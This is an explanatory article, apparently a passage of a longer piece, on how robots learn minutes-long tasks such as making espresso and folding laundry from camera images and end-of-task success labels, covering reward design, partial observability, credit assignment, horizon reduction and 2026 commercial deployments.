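# Robots that learn long tasks from camera images by trial and error: uses, obstacles and safety

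## What does it mean for a robot to learn a long task from raw sensors?

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which engineers obtain a robot's controller from data instead of writing it by hand. Part of the field deals with tasks that last minutes, such as folding laundry or making coffee, and with robots that receive little information besides camera images and a judgment of success or failure at the end of each attempt. Learning from "raw sensors" means that the pixels go straight into the controller, without separate software that first locates objects such as a cup. The general method is reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns by trial and error to choose actions that raise a numerical reward.

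*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that works at a commercial espresso machine with two arms, each with six joints and a two-fingered gripper. It has to pick up the portafilter (the handled metal basket that holds the coffee), set it on the grinder, grind the beans, tamp the grounds, lock the portafilter into the machine, bring a cup, run a full double shot and serve it. An attempt succeeds if the robot does all of this within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as dropping the portafilter or spilling the coffee. Human raters judge each attempt, and the researchers reduce those judgements to a single label of success or failure.

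### The terms, applied to coffee

An observation is what the robot senses at one moment, which here is three images, one from a camera between the arms and one from a camera on each wrist, plus the positions of the joints and grippers. An action is a command of 14 numbers that sets a target position for every joint and gripper. The robot receives 50 of these commands a second. The policy is the learned controller, which turns observations into actions. Researchers write it as $\pi(a \mid o)$, the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$, because the same observation can lead to different actions. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the start until the robot succeeds, fails or reaches the time limit.

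The reward is a number attached to each step, and Amin and colleagues chose one that fits almost any task. Every step before the last gives a reward of −1. The last step gives 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large fixed penalty if it failed. The sum over the episode is the return, so making an espresso in 8,000 steps gives a return of about −8,000, and making it in 7,000 gives about −7,000. The penalty has to be large because otherwise a robot that dropped the portafilter after ten seconds, or 500 steps, would get a return of about −500, higher than that of a robot that made the coffee.

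This reward is sparse, meaning that it gives information about the task only when the robot succeeds or fails. The robot loses 1 point at every step whatever it does, so only the reward at the end distinguishes serving the cup from spilling it.

Grips slip, beans clump and the policy itself has some randomness, so one policy earns different returns on different attempts. What counts is the average, the expected return:

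$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \rho_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is one trajectory (the full record of observations and actions in an episode), $\rho_\pi$ is the distribution of trajectories that policy $\pi$ produces, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with a higher $J$. Many treatments also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which Amin and colleagues leave out.

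Two more quantities help in that search. The value function is a learned estimate of the total reward still to come from a given situation:

$$V^\pi(o_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}\right]$$

The company's plain-language account of the same system, Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), compares this to chess, where a value function would predict the chance of winning from the current board. For the coffee robot, leaving failures aside, the value is minus the number of steps still to go. The advantage is how much better an action turns out than the value function expected:

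$$A^\pi(o_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V^\pi(o_{t+N})\right] - V^\pi(o_t)$$

When the robot practises a particular task, Amin and colleagues set $N$ to 50 steps, which is one second. Suppose the value function estimates that the robot is 6,000 steps from a finished espresso. One second later, the robot has lost 1 point for each of the 50 steps, and the estimate is 5,900. The advantage is −50 − 5,900 + 6,000 = +50, so the movement saved one second compared with the earlier estimate. If the gripper had instead closed on the portafilter at a bad angle and the estimate had risen to 6,400 steps, the advantage would have been −450, well before anything visibly failed.

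### Why an image is not the state of the world

For simplicity, all of these formulas take the observation as their input. Strictly, the input should be the state, which is everything about the world that affects what happens next. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains the difference. If an agent always knows the state, it faces a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the expected reward depend only on the present state and the action. If the agent receives only observations, which depend on the state without fully revealing it, the problem is partially observable.

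Kaelbling and colleagues begin with the example of a robot in an office building where one corridor junction can look like another. A policy that maps the latest observation straight to an action does the same thing in every place that looks the same. The robot therefore needs memory, which they formalise as a belief state that assigns a probability to each possible state of the world. The robot updates these probabilities after every action and observation.

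Their example shows how a robot can use its history to estimate where it is, even when its view stays the same. The robot moves along a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes the robot west, but a robot that runs into either end stays where it is. The robot starts out equally likely to be on any of the three identical squares. If it moves east and does not find the goal, it should assign a probability of 10% to the first square, 45% to the second and 45% to the fourth. If it moves east again and still does not find the goal, the probability that it is on the fourth square rises to 73.6%.

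A coffee robot's cameras also miss a good deal. Once the robot has locked the portafilter into the machine, the images can no longer show whether it tamped the grounds. Its arm can also block the camera's view of the object it is reaching for. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, a cooking robot that has to remember which stages of a recipe it has finished. *ME-Brain-1.0* (2026) uses the term "state aliasing" for cases where different underlying states give indistinguishable observations.

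Torne and colleagues point out that many of the best policies still act on the current observation alone. Amin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they treat the observation as a full state, an assumption that is common in the field but not true in general. It probably does little harm when each stage of a job looks different, as a full cup looks different from an empty one. It does more harm when two stages look alike, so Torne and colleagues gave their policy up to 54 seconds of past images and a running text summary of what it had done, and used the combination on tasks of up to 15 minutes.

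### How large and how long

π0.6, the network underneath the espresso system, takes images of 448 by 448 pixels, according to the documentation of OpenTau, an independent reimplementation. Each pixel has three colour values, so one image holds 602,112 numbers and three images hold 1,806,336. The joints and grippers add 14. Input made up of this many numbers is called high-dimensional. Smaller images reduce the count but still leave it large. *RoboQuest* (2026), a study in simulation, uses three views of 224 by 224 pixels, which hold 451,584 numbers. Most of these values are irrelevant to making the coffee. A portafilter sitting a few millimetres off its seat changes only a small patch of the image, whereas switching on a lamp changes nearly every value.

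At 50 commands a second, a 200-second attempt at the coffee task takes 10,000 control steps, and the robot receives only one success label, at the end. The same team's box-assembly task has a limit of 600 seconds, which allows up to 30,000 steps. When an attempt fails, the label doesn't identify which command caused the failure.

Robots rarely make 10,000 separate decisions, however. In *π0*, an earlier model from the same company (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the policy outputs an action chunk, which is a short sequence of motor commands produced in one decision. Each chunk holds 50 commands, or one second of movement at 50 commands a second. Chunks of that size shorten the espresso task's horizon, the number of decisions between the start and the rewarded outcome, from 10,000 to 200, while the robot moves for just as long.

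During that second, however, the robot is acting on old images. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a later model in the series, still predicts 50 commands at a time but carries out only the first 15 or 25 before switching to a new chunk. For a 200-second task at 50 commands a second, these options compare as follows.

| Commands carried out per decision | Time between decisions | Decisions in 200 seconds |
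|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 s | 10,000 |
| 15 | 0.3 s | about 667 |
| 25 | 0.5 s | 400 |
| 50 | 1 s | 200 |

Every row still ends in a single label.

### Programming, copying and practising

Reinforcement learning is one of several ways to get a controller, and the oldest alternative is to write one. A programmer can specify each position the arm should reach, which works well when every part arrives in the same place. A more flexible version is model predictive control, which *World-Value-Action Model* (2026) defines as choosing actions by optimising predicted future trajectories over a finite horizon. In its classical form, someone must supply a model of how things move, which is hard to do for wet coffee grounds or a crumpled shirt. A packaging-robot business that Physical Intelligence quotes calls traditional automation "often too rigid to be practical" for packing online orders. The business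 uses Physical Intelligence's models, so it isn't neutral, but the variety it complains of (different items, soft packaging, other people's machinery) is real.

Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce the actions people took in recorded demonstrations. Usually a person steers the robot's arms by remote control while a computer logs images and commands. Training then raises the probability that the policy assigns to the person's action at each moment:

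$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a) \sim \text{demonstrations}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid o)\right]$$

This formula contains no reward and measures only how closely the policy matches the person. Imitation is far easier to get started with than reinforcement learning, because a 200-second demonstration supplies 10,000 correct answers, one for every command, while an episode of practice supplies one bit. But the formula also treats slow or clumsy demonstrations as correct. Reinforcement learning scores what the robot achieves in its own attempts, so a policy can in principle become faster and more reliable than its teachers.

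The espresso robot's makers first trained it on human demonstrations, then let it practise with success labels and occasional interventions, in which a person takes over during an episode to correct the robot.

### From the network down to the motors

The policy here is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network pre-trained on images and text that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Black and colleagues built theirs from a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They added a smaller network of 300 million parameters, the "action expert", which refines random noise into a chunk of commands over ten passes. The espresso system has the same design, with a vision-language model of 4 billion parameters and an action expert of 860 million. *Rho* (2026), from another team, also follows this design, and reserves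 32 slots for the robot's joint readings and commands so that robots with one arm or several can share a network.

The action expert sits between other layers. At the top, a high-level policy breaks the job into subtasks in plain words, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and updates them less often than the robot needs new movements. The VLA turns the current subtask and images into a chunk. Computing a chunk takes time, so Ai and colleagues trained their model to handle delays of up to 240 milliseconds, during which the robot keeps following the previous chunk.

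The commands then go to a low-level controller, conventional software that turns them into motor torques and can limit force and speed. Ai and colleagues use a proportional-derivative controller, which pushes each joint towards its target with a torque that grows with the remaining distance and damps fast movement. So even the most heavily learned robots still use some hand-written control. With this controller, the policy sets target positions and the resulting force depends on what is in the way, so the same command can move an arm through empty air or press it against a countertop.

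### From grasping to vision-language-action models

Real robots that learned from camera images started with short tasks. The forerunners that Amin and colleagues list include *End-to-end training of deep visuomotor policies*, which Sergey Levine and colleagues published in 2016, and QT-Opt, a 2018 system that applied reinforcement learning to grasping at a larger scale. Robots could collect their own training data, but as Black and colleagues observe, this suited simple actions like grasping and pushing. For more dexterous tasks, researchers mostly used demonstrations, often ten hours or less.

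The next advance came from large-scale imitation. In 2023 Google DeepMind's RT-2 adapted a vision-language model to control robots, coding actions much like words of text. In 2024 Black and colleagues replaced that coding with continuous chunks of actions and trained on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations from seven robot configurations and 68 tasks. Their robots folded laundry and assembled boxes without reinforcement learning. The espresso system of November 2025 started from this kind of model and brought back trial and error.

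Since then the two methods have become harder to distinguish. Ai and colleagues reported in April 2026 that one general model could make espresso about as well as the specialist, with no extra training for that task. But some of its training data came from episodes the specialist had recorded while practising, so it was partly copying what another policy had learned by trial and error. Networks have meanwhile grown about a hundredfold. The model in *ScaleVLA* (November 2026) has 552 billion parameters and learns its actions from demonstrations.

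## Which robot tasks depend on this kind of learning?

Making espresso and folding shirts differ from most robot jobs in three ways, and each difference gives a test for other tasks.

One test is whether the robot must react to what it sees. If it could do the task by replaying the joint movements from one good attempt, it needs no camera and probably no learning. Replay fails in an unfamiliar house because, as Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) points out, every home has different objects in different places.

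*RoboHorizon* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "long-horizon" for tasks whose stages depend on one another. Its example is taking shoes out of a box, where the robot has to open the lid before it can grasp the first shoe. A task doesn't qualify just because it takes hours. Unloading a truck takes a long time, but a mistake with one carton rarely affects those unloaded much later.

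In some tasks, such as folding a shirt, success is easy to recognise but partial progress is much harder to score with a formula. The robot must spread the crumpled cloth before folding it, so the cloth's visible area grows and then shrinks. Rewarding either change would encourage the wrong action during part of the task. More generally, Su, Kong and colleagues (2026) write in *IG-RFT* that rewards given only at the end often make training unstable, while step-by-step rewards are hard to carry over to other tasks.

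A task that passes all three tests suits trial-and-error learning from images and a final label, though imitation might still be enough. Whether a task passes also depends on how tidy its starting point is. Amin and colleagues, for example, used one laundry task with 11 types of garment and another with a single orange T-shirt that always started flat in the same position. The second is much closer to something an engineer could program.

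| Task | What the robot must see | Length of one attempt | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding varied laundry | Edges, collars and layers of crumpled cloth | 2 to 8 minutes a garment | Garment folded and stacked | Passes |
| Assembling boxes | Creases, flaps, position of the label | Up to 10 minutes | Flat sheet turned into a stacked box | Passes |
| Assembling furniture | Holes, pegs, which way parts face | Minutes | All parts joined | Passes |
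| Operating kitchen appliances | Handles, slots, cups, spills | 3 to 4 minutes | Drink served or machine loaded | Passes |
| Tidying homes | Scattered objects, furniture, free floor | 1 to several minutes | Every object in its place | Passes |
| Multi-step laboratory work | Caps, liquid levels, labels | Minutes to hours | Every step done correctly | Passes if someone can check the result |
| Swapping cables | Plug, latch, port, cables in the way | Seconds to minutes | Right cable seated in the right port | Passes, narrowly |
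| Single insertion | Part and hole | Seconds | Part seated | Too short |
| Walking | Often nothing | Continuous | Upright and moving as commanded | Needs little vision; progress easy to score |
| Warehouse picking | The next item | Seconds | Item moved | Short, nearly independent attempts |
| Navigation | Obstacles and landmarks | Minutes | Arrival | Progress easy to score |
| Driving | Road, signs, other road users | Minutes to hours | Safe arrival | Much of the progress easy to score |
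| Surgery | Tissue, instruments, bleeding | Minutes to hours | Patient recovers | Success hard to recognise at the time |
| Fixed industrial motion | Nothing | Seconds | Part in place | Needs no reaction to images |

### Tasks that pass

Laundry is the most common example, partly because cloth takes so many shapes. In the simplest version that Amin and colleagues tested, the robot has 200 seconds to take a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, flatten it, fold it and stack it. Another version covers 11 garment types, including jeans, socks and underwear. For that version, the team measured success on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items, and allowed 500 seconds. Sunday, a home-robot company, had its robot pull matching socks from a pile, ball them up and drop them in a basket. The company notes that a sock can deform in countless ways and that parts of it can be hidden from the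 cameras.

These times are shorter than some descriptions suggest. In Amin and colleagues' tests, the time limits for scored attempts ranged from 200 to 600 seconds (about 3 to 10 minutes), although they write that their tasks last 5 to 15 minutes. humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026) reports that Sunday's robot, Memo, took a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per fold.

Box assembly had the longest limit. The robot folds a flat sheet of cardboard into a box, sticks on a label and puts the box in the right spot in a crate. A crease in the wrong place may not cause a visible problem until the flaps fail to meet. Furniture assembly is similar, since a leg fitted backwards can block the next part. Chen and colleagues included three furniture-assembly tasks in their tests.

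To use a consumer espresso machine, Sunday's robot holds the portafilter in the air with one hand and tamps the coffee with the other, which the company says takes millimetre-level precision. Loading a dishwasher involves more objects but requires less precision. A robot running Helix 02, a model from the humanoid-robot company Figure, does this in four minutes without human intervention, according to Sacra's investor-research profile *figure ai*. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* lists touch sensors in the fingertips and the positions of the robot's joints as inputs, in addition to cameras in the head and palms.

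Figure has also published unusually strict rules for judging household chores. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and tested a newer model, Helix 2.5, in rooms where it had collected no data. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that the robot had to put away all of 13 to 15 toys, fold a towel completely and place it in a basket, or make a bed with the pillows and the corners of the quilt in the top third and the surface flat. An attempt failed if any part of the chore was incomplete or a person intervened for safety. Figure had already trained the robot on all three chores in other places, so only the homes and objects were new.

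Robots score lower on long tasks when a single mistake counts as failure. A robot that put away each toy with 94% reliability would clear a room of 14 toys only about 42% of the time. *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026) reports actual success rates of 40% for toys and 67% for beds. Figure's robot tidied a living room in about a minute and a half on video but needed more than five minutes for four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). In the tidying video, the robot missed its first grasp of the last object and tried again from another angle. A robot replaying fixed motions without visual feedback would not have noticed the miss.

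Only some laboratory work depends on this kind of learning. Moving liquid between the wells of a standard plastic plate is a fixed motion, and laboratories have long used programmed machines for it. The work between machines is less regular. It includes opening tubes of different makes, weighing out a sticky powder, noticing that a cap has cross-threaded, and carrying samples from one instrument to the next. The steps also depend on one another, so a tube contaminated at the start can spoil a measurement hours later.

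Laboratory attempts are hard to label as successes or failures, because an unexpected result may come from the robot mishandling a sample or from the chemistry itself. To get a useful label, the laboratory can run a reference sample with a known result or have a person inspect each stage. Running a reference sample uses up time and materials on every practice attempt, so it suits short protocols better than day-long ones.

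Swapping a network cable only just passes the second test. The robot has to find the right plug among others, release its latch, pull it out without snagging nearby cables, and push the new one fully in. Each step takes seconds, but pulling the wrong cable at the start ruins the job even if the robot does the rest well. Success is easy to check because the equipment at the other end detects whether there is a connection. This is also one of the few current applications where a named company reports using reinforcement learning. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), a post on the blog of the chip-maker NVIDIA, describes how the company MicroAGI used reinforcement learning in simulation to further train NVIDIA's general robot model, GR00T 2, for use on a robotic arm.

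### Tasks that pass only in part

Pushing one plug into one socket requires vision or touch, and success is easy to detect, but the task takes only seconds, so few earlier actions could have caused a failure. Practice therefore takes little time. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence reported that reinforcement learning on the robot itself had improved throughput on precise tasks with only a few hours of data.

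Walking on reasonably even ground doesn't require learning from camera images or infrequent rewards. A robot can manage with joint and balance sensing, and a computer can score its speed and posture many times a second, which is part of why walking is easier to learn. Figure trained the lowest control layer of Helix 02 entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments. On stairs and rubble, a robot does need to see, but it can still be rewarded frequently.

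Whether warehouse picking is a long task depends on how many steps are included. Taking one box off a pile requires a camera, but the attempt is short and has little effect on later ones. Chen and colleagues count warehouse picking as a long task, but they include reading the order, collecting the items and packing them. Packing alone can also be a long task, and parcel packing is one of the four long tasks that Su and colleagues used.

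Robots that do short picking tasks have done well commercially. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots have unloaded more than 50 million boxes at customers' sites and now handle about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Each box is a separate short attempt, and engineers can see clearly within seconds whether it worked, so the total isn't evidence that robots can handle long tasks.

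Navigation, driving and surgery all require a machine to react to images, and all can take a long time. The assessments here depend on how the tasks are structured, not on how well current machines do them.

A robot that has a map and knows roughly where it is can measure its remaining distance to the goal at every moment. This gives it a frequent reward, even if the straight line to the goal sometimes leads into a dead end. The problem is harder when the robot has no map and has never entered the building. Searching for a particular object there may pass all three tests.

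For driving, software can score lane position, the gap to the car ahead and progress along the route. Many mistakes also show their effects within seconds. A label for the trip's final outcome is less useful than it is for laundry, because nearly every ordinary trip ends safely and the failures that matter most are rare. A developer that relied on crashes for examples of failure would learn slowly and endanger other people.

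Surgery easily passes the first two tests, since a cut made early limits everything the surgeon can do later. It fails the third because an operation that looks successful may lead to an infection or a leak days afterwards, and a patient may do badly for reasons unrelated to the surgeon's technique. Parts of an operation are easier to judge. Random exploration on a patient is unacceptable, but a robot can practise suturing on artificial tissue, and a person can inspect a knot or a row of stitches straight away, so suturing comes closer to passing than the whole operation does.

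### Tasks that need no learning

A robot that welds the same seam on identical brackets can repeat a programmed path. A learned controller would add cost and uncertainty without doing the job better. Engineers can often make a harder task this repetitive by changing the surroundings. For example, a jig that holds every part in the same position removes most of the robot's need for vision. This is rarely possible in homes, where people don't want their belongings fixed in place.

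Restricting the objects a robot handles removes some of the variation it must cope with. The French company Gobano Robotics ran a robot for an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, where it only took white towels from a heap and folded them. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *Robots are finally folding towels* that Gobano claims a 99.5% success rate at 68% of a human worker's throughput. The robot still has to look, because no two heaps are alike, but it doesn't have to handle other laundry, such as shirts with buttons.

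### Who uses learned controllers in 2026

Companies use learned controllers for paid work in laundries and warehouses, usually with people on call. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two businesses that run its models. Weave's robots fold customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and remote specialists step in when a fold goes wrong. After Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the model's pre-training, interventions per load fell by half and runs of missed grasps fell by 42%. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses across the United States, and worked at 96.4% autonomy in one full shift.

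If that figure is a share of working time, as Weave's measure of autonomy is, an eight-hour shift includes about 17 minutes of human help. One remote worker could then cover at most 27 robots, provided no two needed help at the same time. Both businesses used versions of the models that Physical Intelligence had adapted by supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation learning. These deployments are evidence for imitation learning on long tasks, but they don't show how much trial and error would add.

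Figure's humanoids have helped build more than 30,000 BMW X3 cars at one plant, where 40 of the newer Figure 03 robots now work, according to Sacra. Other factory projects are at an earlier stage. Docca reports that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn is applying NVIDIA's GR00T 2 model to building servers, Siemens is evaluating it for industrial uses, and Nexuni is testing it on laundry. NVIDIA's account may be optimistic because it supplies the model.

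Payment for a robot's work is poor evidence that the robot is autonomous. Tau Robotics, for example, sells home cleanings in San Francisco, but people pilot its robots remotely. ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) reported a price of 30 dollars an hour for selected applicants in July. By November, Tau charged 60 dollars for a weekly visit by two robots or 100 dollars for a single visit, according to Newsroom America's summary of a reporter's test, *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026).

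At the reporter's first cleaning, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. The second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. To make a bed or fold laundry, the robot copies a pilot's motions through sensors, but a co-founder says it can vacuum and mop without help. Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings. It uses the recordings to train models meant to replace its pilots.

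People can also order their own robot. In July Weave opened preorders for Isaac 1, designed to sort laundry, make beds and tidy rooms, at $7,999 or $449 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026). By December robots from Weave and LG were on sale, though DeGeurin describes them as products for early adopters. 1X's home robot Neo costs $20,000, and DeGeurin notes that a person in a virtual-reality headset may be steering it during chores.

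The best evidence so far for a robot working alone in homes comes from a trial in autumn 2026, when Sunday placed its robot Memo with 20 households from its waiting list. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that over several weeks Memo did 121 folding jobs, handled 1,860 garments and worked without remote control for 99.8% of the task time. At the median speed from Sunday's earlier test, that many garments would take about 69 hours, so the remaining 0.2% would be roughly eight minutes. The 99.8% figure comes from Sunday itself, and it measures time without a remote operator, not the share of garments that the households found well folded.

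Memo's training also combined copying with practice. Volunteers wearing sensor gloves first recorded household chores, and robots then practised on their own at Sunday's test facility and corrected their errors, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026).

Several other well-known systems are still in demonstration or early access. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* shows robots tying knots and screwing in light bulbs, and has a waitlist for testers. Taku's makers say it can load washers, fold towels, chop vegetables and stock shelves, according to ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026). Physical Intelligence opened a beta service in October 2026 that lets other companies adapt its models to their own robots. Humanoids of any kind remain rare at work. Hart cites an International Federation of Robotics count of roughly 7,000 in industrial and professional service use in 2025.

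## Why is one reward at the end of a long task so hard to learn from?

A robot that receives one label per attempt has two separate problems, and solving one may do little to solve the other. The first is exploration. The robot has to succeed at least occasionally, because if every attempt fails, it has no successes to compare with its failures. The second is credit assignment, which means working out which of the thousands of actions in an attempt caused it to succeed or fail.

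### Reaching success by chance

Suppose a task has eight stages, and a robot making random movements gets through each stage one time in ten. If the stages are independent, the robot completes all eight with probability $0.1^8$, or once in 100 million episodes. At one episode a minute, the first success would take about 190 years on average. The wait shrinks quickly as the robot gets better at each stage.

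| Chance of passing each stage | Full successes | Average wait at one episode a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 million | 190 years |
| 30% | 1 in 15,000 | 11 days |
| 50% | 1 in 256 | 4 hours |
| 80% | 1 in 6 | 6 minutes |

Random exploration can fail even on short tasks. Heravi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *LEACL*, trained a simulated arm on five household tasks, rewarding it only for finishing each one. It scored 0% on all five, including opening a drawer, which a human expert divides into two subtasks.

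In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026) took four tasks from ManiSkill, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and made them ten times longer, as happens when a robot does the same job but issues commands ten times as often. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had a success rate of 0% at the deadline the researchers set for each task. It sometimes succeeded during training, with an average success rate of 7.2% over the whole run.

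### Finding the actions that mattered

The simplest way to assign credit is to make every action in a successful attempt more likely and every action in a failed one less likely. This treats useful and useless actions in an attempt the same way, and its effect on the useless ones averages out only over many attempts.

Suppose the espresso robot succeeds half the time, and a slightly higher grip on the portafilter would raise that to 52%. The robot needs about 5,000 attempts with each grip for the gap of two percentage points to reach twice its standard error. At 200 seconds an attempt, all 10,000 attempts take 23 days without a break.

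A value function can speed up learning by scoring each action soon after the robot takes it, but the value function also has to learn from the label at the end, and its scores can easily be wrong when the task takes thousands of steps.

### What discounting does to a distant reward

Many algorithms multiply a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay, so a success worth 1 is worth $\gamma^T$ from $T$ steps away. With the common choice of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward loses half its value every 69 steps, or 1.4 seconds at 50 commands a second. From the start of a 10,000-step espresso attempt, the finished coffee is worth $0.99^{10{,}000}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-44}$, which is effectively zero. If the robot makes only one decision per second, the same attempt takes 200 decisions, and the coffee is worth $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13.

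A discount factor of 0.9999 would keep the coffee's value at 0.37 when it is 10,000 steps away. But wasting one step would lower that value by only 0.01%, and a network's errors can easily be larger. Amin and colleagues avoided the shrinking reward by leaving out the discount, but their value function still had to predict an outcome thousands of steps away.

### Estimates built on other estimates

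Monte Carlo methods train the value function on the total reward the robot received by the end of the episode. This total involves no guesses, but it is noisy. Two attempts that start identically can end differently because a grip slipped minutes later in one of them. The total also reflects how well the robot behaved in the recordings, which may be far from the best it could do.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning waits for only one step. In Q-learning, the best-known version, the network learns $Q(o_t, a_t)$, the value of taking action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$, by moving its estimate towards this target:

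$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o_{t+1}, a')$$

The last term is the network's estimate for the next step, so any error in it passes back to the step before. Taking the maximum makes this worse, because it tends to pick actions that the network overrates.

If each update makes the estimate too optimistic by a tenth of a step, the errors add up to 1,000 steps over 10,000 steps without discounting. That is as large as the difference between making an espresso in 8,000 steps and making it in 7,000. An $n$-step return adds up $n$ actual rewards before it uses an estimate, so errors accumulate over fewer updates. With $n = 50$, there are 200 updates, and the same error per update adds up to 20 steps.

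*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect with a simulated combination lock. At each of up to 4,096 positions, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The training data covered the positions evenly, so exploration did not affect the results. One-step and 64-step Q-learning matched their own targets about equally well, but one-step learning produced estimates much further from the true values. Its errors grew with distance from the goal, and larger networks or slower learning did little to reduce them.

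In a harder test, a simulated humanoid has to walk through a large maze, which takes thousands of steps. The reward is −1 at each step until it reaches the goal, so no true value can be above zero. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) found that the average value estimate rose above zero in 14 of 15 runs of one-step learning, and later exceeded 900. One-step learning solved none of the five maze tasks.

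Longer returns helped only up to a point. Success averaged 38.4% with $n = 4$ but fell to 6.1% with $n = 64$. A 64-step return scores an action as if the humanoid will repeat the next 63 recorded actions, so a good action followed by poor ones gets a low score.

Abraham and colleagues' method reached 75.7%. It keeps the one-step targets and adds a penalty when an estimate contradicts a recording. For example, if a recording shows the humanoid reaching the goal in 300 steps, the best policy can't need 400. A matching penalty lowers estimates that are too optimistic. This reasoning is exact only if the same actions always have the same effects, because otherwise the recorded attempt may have been lucky. The method still did at least as well as one-step learning when the researchers added random noise to the actions.

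### Why more data is not enough

Park and colleagues also tested whether more data would overcome the problem. They generated up to a billion recorded steps for each of four simulated tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount, and gave the algorithms object positions instead of images so that poor vision couldn't explain a failure. None of the four standard methods they tried, including pure imitation, solved all four tasks. All four methods failed completely at moving eight cubes into place, and using a network with 591 million parameters didn't fix this. Methods that shortened the horizon did much better, but none mastered every task.

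In a follow-up, *Transitive RL*, Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025) shortened the chain of estimates further by joining pairs of segments. If the robot can get from A to B in 40 steps and from B to C in 60, it can get from A to C in at most 100. Each round of joining can double the length covered, so 10,000 steps need about 14 rounds in the ideal case. They compared the approaches on the humanoid maze and on two puzzles in which a robot arm presses buttons to switch off a grid of lights.

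| Task | One-step TD | Monte Carlo | Joining segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze | 3% | 79% | 79% |
| Puzzle, 4 by 5 buttons | 19% | 47% | 97% |
| Puzzle, 4 by 6 buttons | 13% | 37% | 51% |

Monte Carlo's 79% isn't directly comparable with the 6.1% for 64-step returns in the same maze because the two teams used different training procedures. Joining segments suits tasks that aim to reach a particular state as fast as possible, and the version tested assumes that actions have predictable effects. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports that errors build up more slowly when the algorithm learns the values of short segments before those of the longer segments that contain them.

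Shortening the horizon also has a drawback. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) shows that a fixed multi-step return can make learning more stable but hide a critical decision within those steps. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training only on fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies impossible to tell apart, even with unlimited data. For instance, two ways of picking up a portafilter might look equally good for ten seconds, even if only one lets the robot lock it into the espresso machine later.

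### Starting from demonstrations

Demonstrations mainly help with exploration. A policy trained to copy people may pass each stage 80% of the time instead of 10%, so it completes the task often enough to learn from its own attempts. This requires that someone can perform the task by controlling the robot's arms, and that the recordings cover situations like those the robot will meet.

Moroncelli and colleagues used demonstrations indirectly in their tenfold longer tasks. During training, they occasionally got an action from OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model trained on demonstrations, and penalised the learner for choosing a different one. This raised average success at the deadline from 0% to 40.3%, close to the 40% that OpenVLA averaged by itself. With a weaker version of OpenVLA, which succeeded about 10% of the time, the learner's average rose to only 8.3%. These figures suggest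 that the learner mostly picked up what OpenVLA could already do.

On ordinary-length tasks with poorly designed rewards, the team used only the direction of each suggested movement and switched the hints off once the learner was improving. Average success was 78.1%, compared with 34.2% for PPO alone. Some of these policies also worked on a physical arm, which lifted cubes in 70% of 20 trials and picked and placed objects in 80%. The tenfold longer tasks ran only in simulation, where the learner received exact object positions.

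### Making fewer, longer decisions

Action chunks shorten the horizon, but they make the algorithm choose more numbers at once. If each command to the robot has 14 numbers, a chunk of 16 commands has 224. A value function can badly overestimate combinations of these numbers that are missing from its training data.

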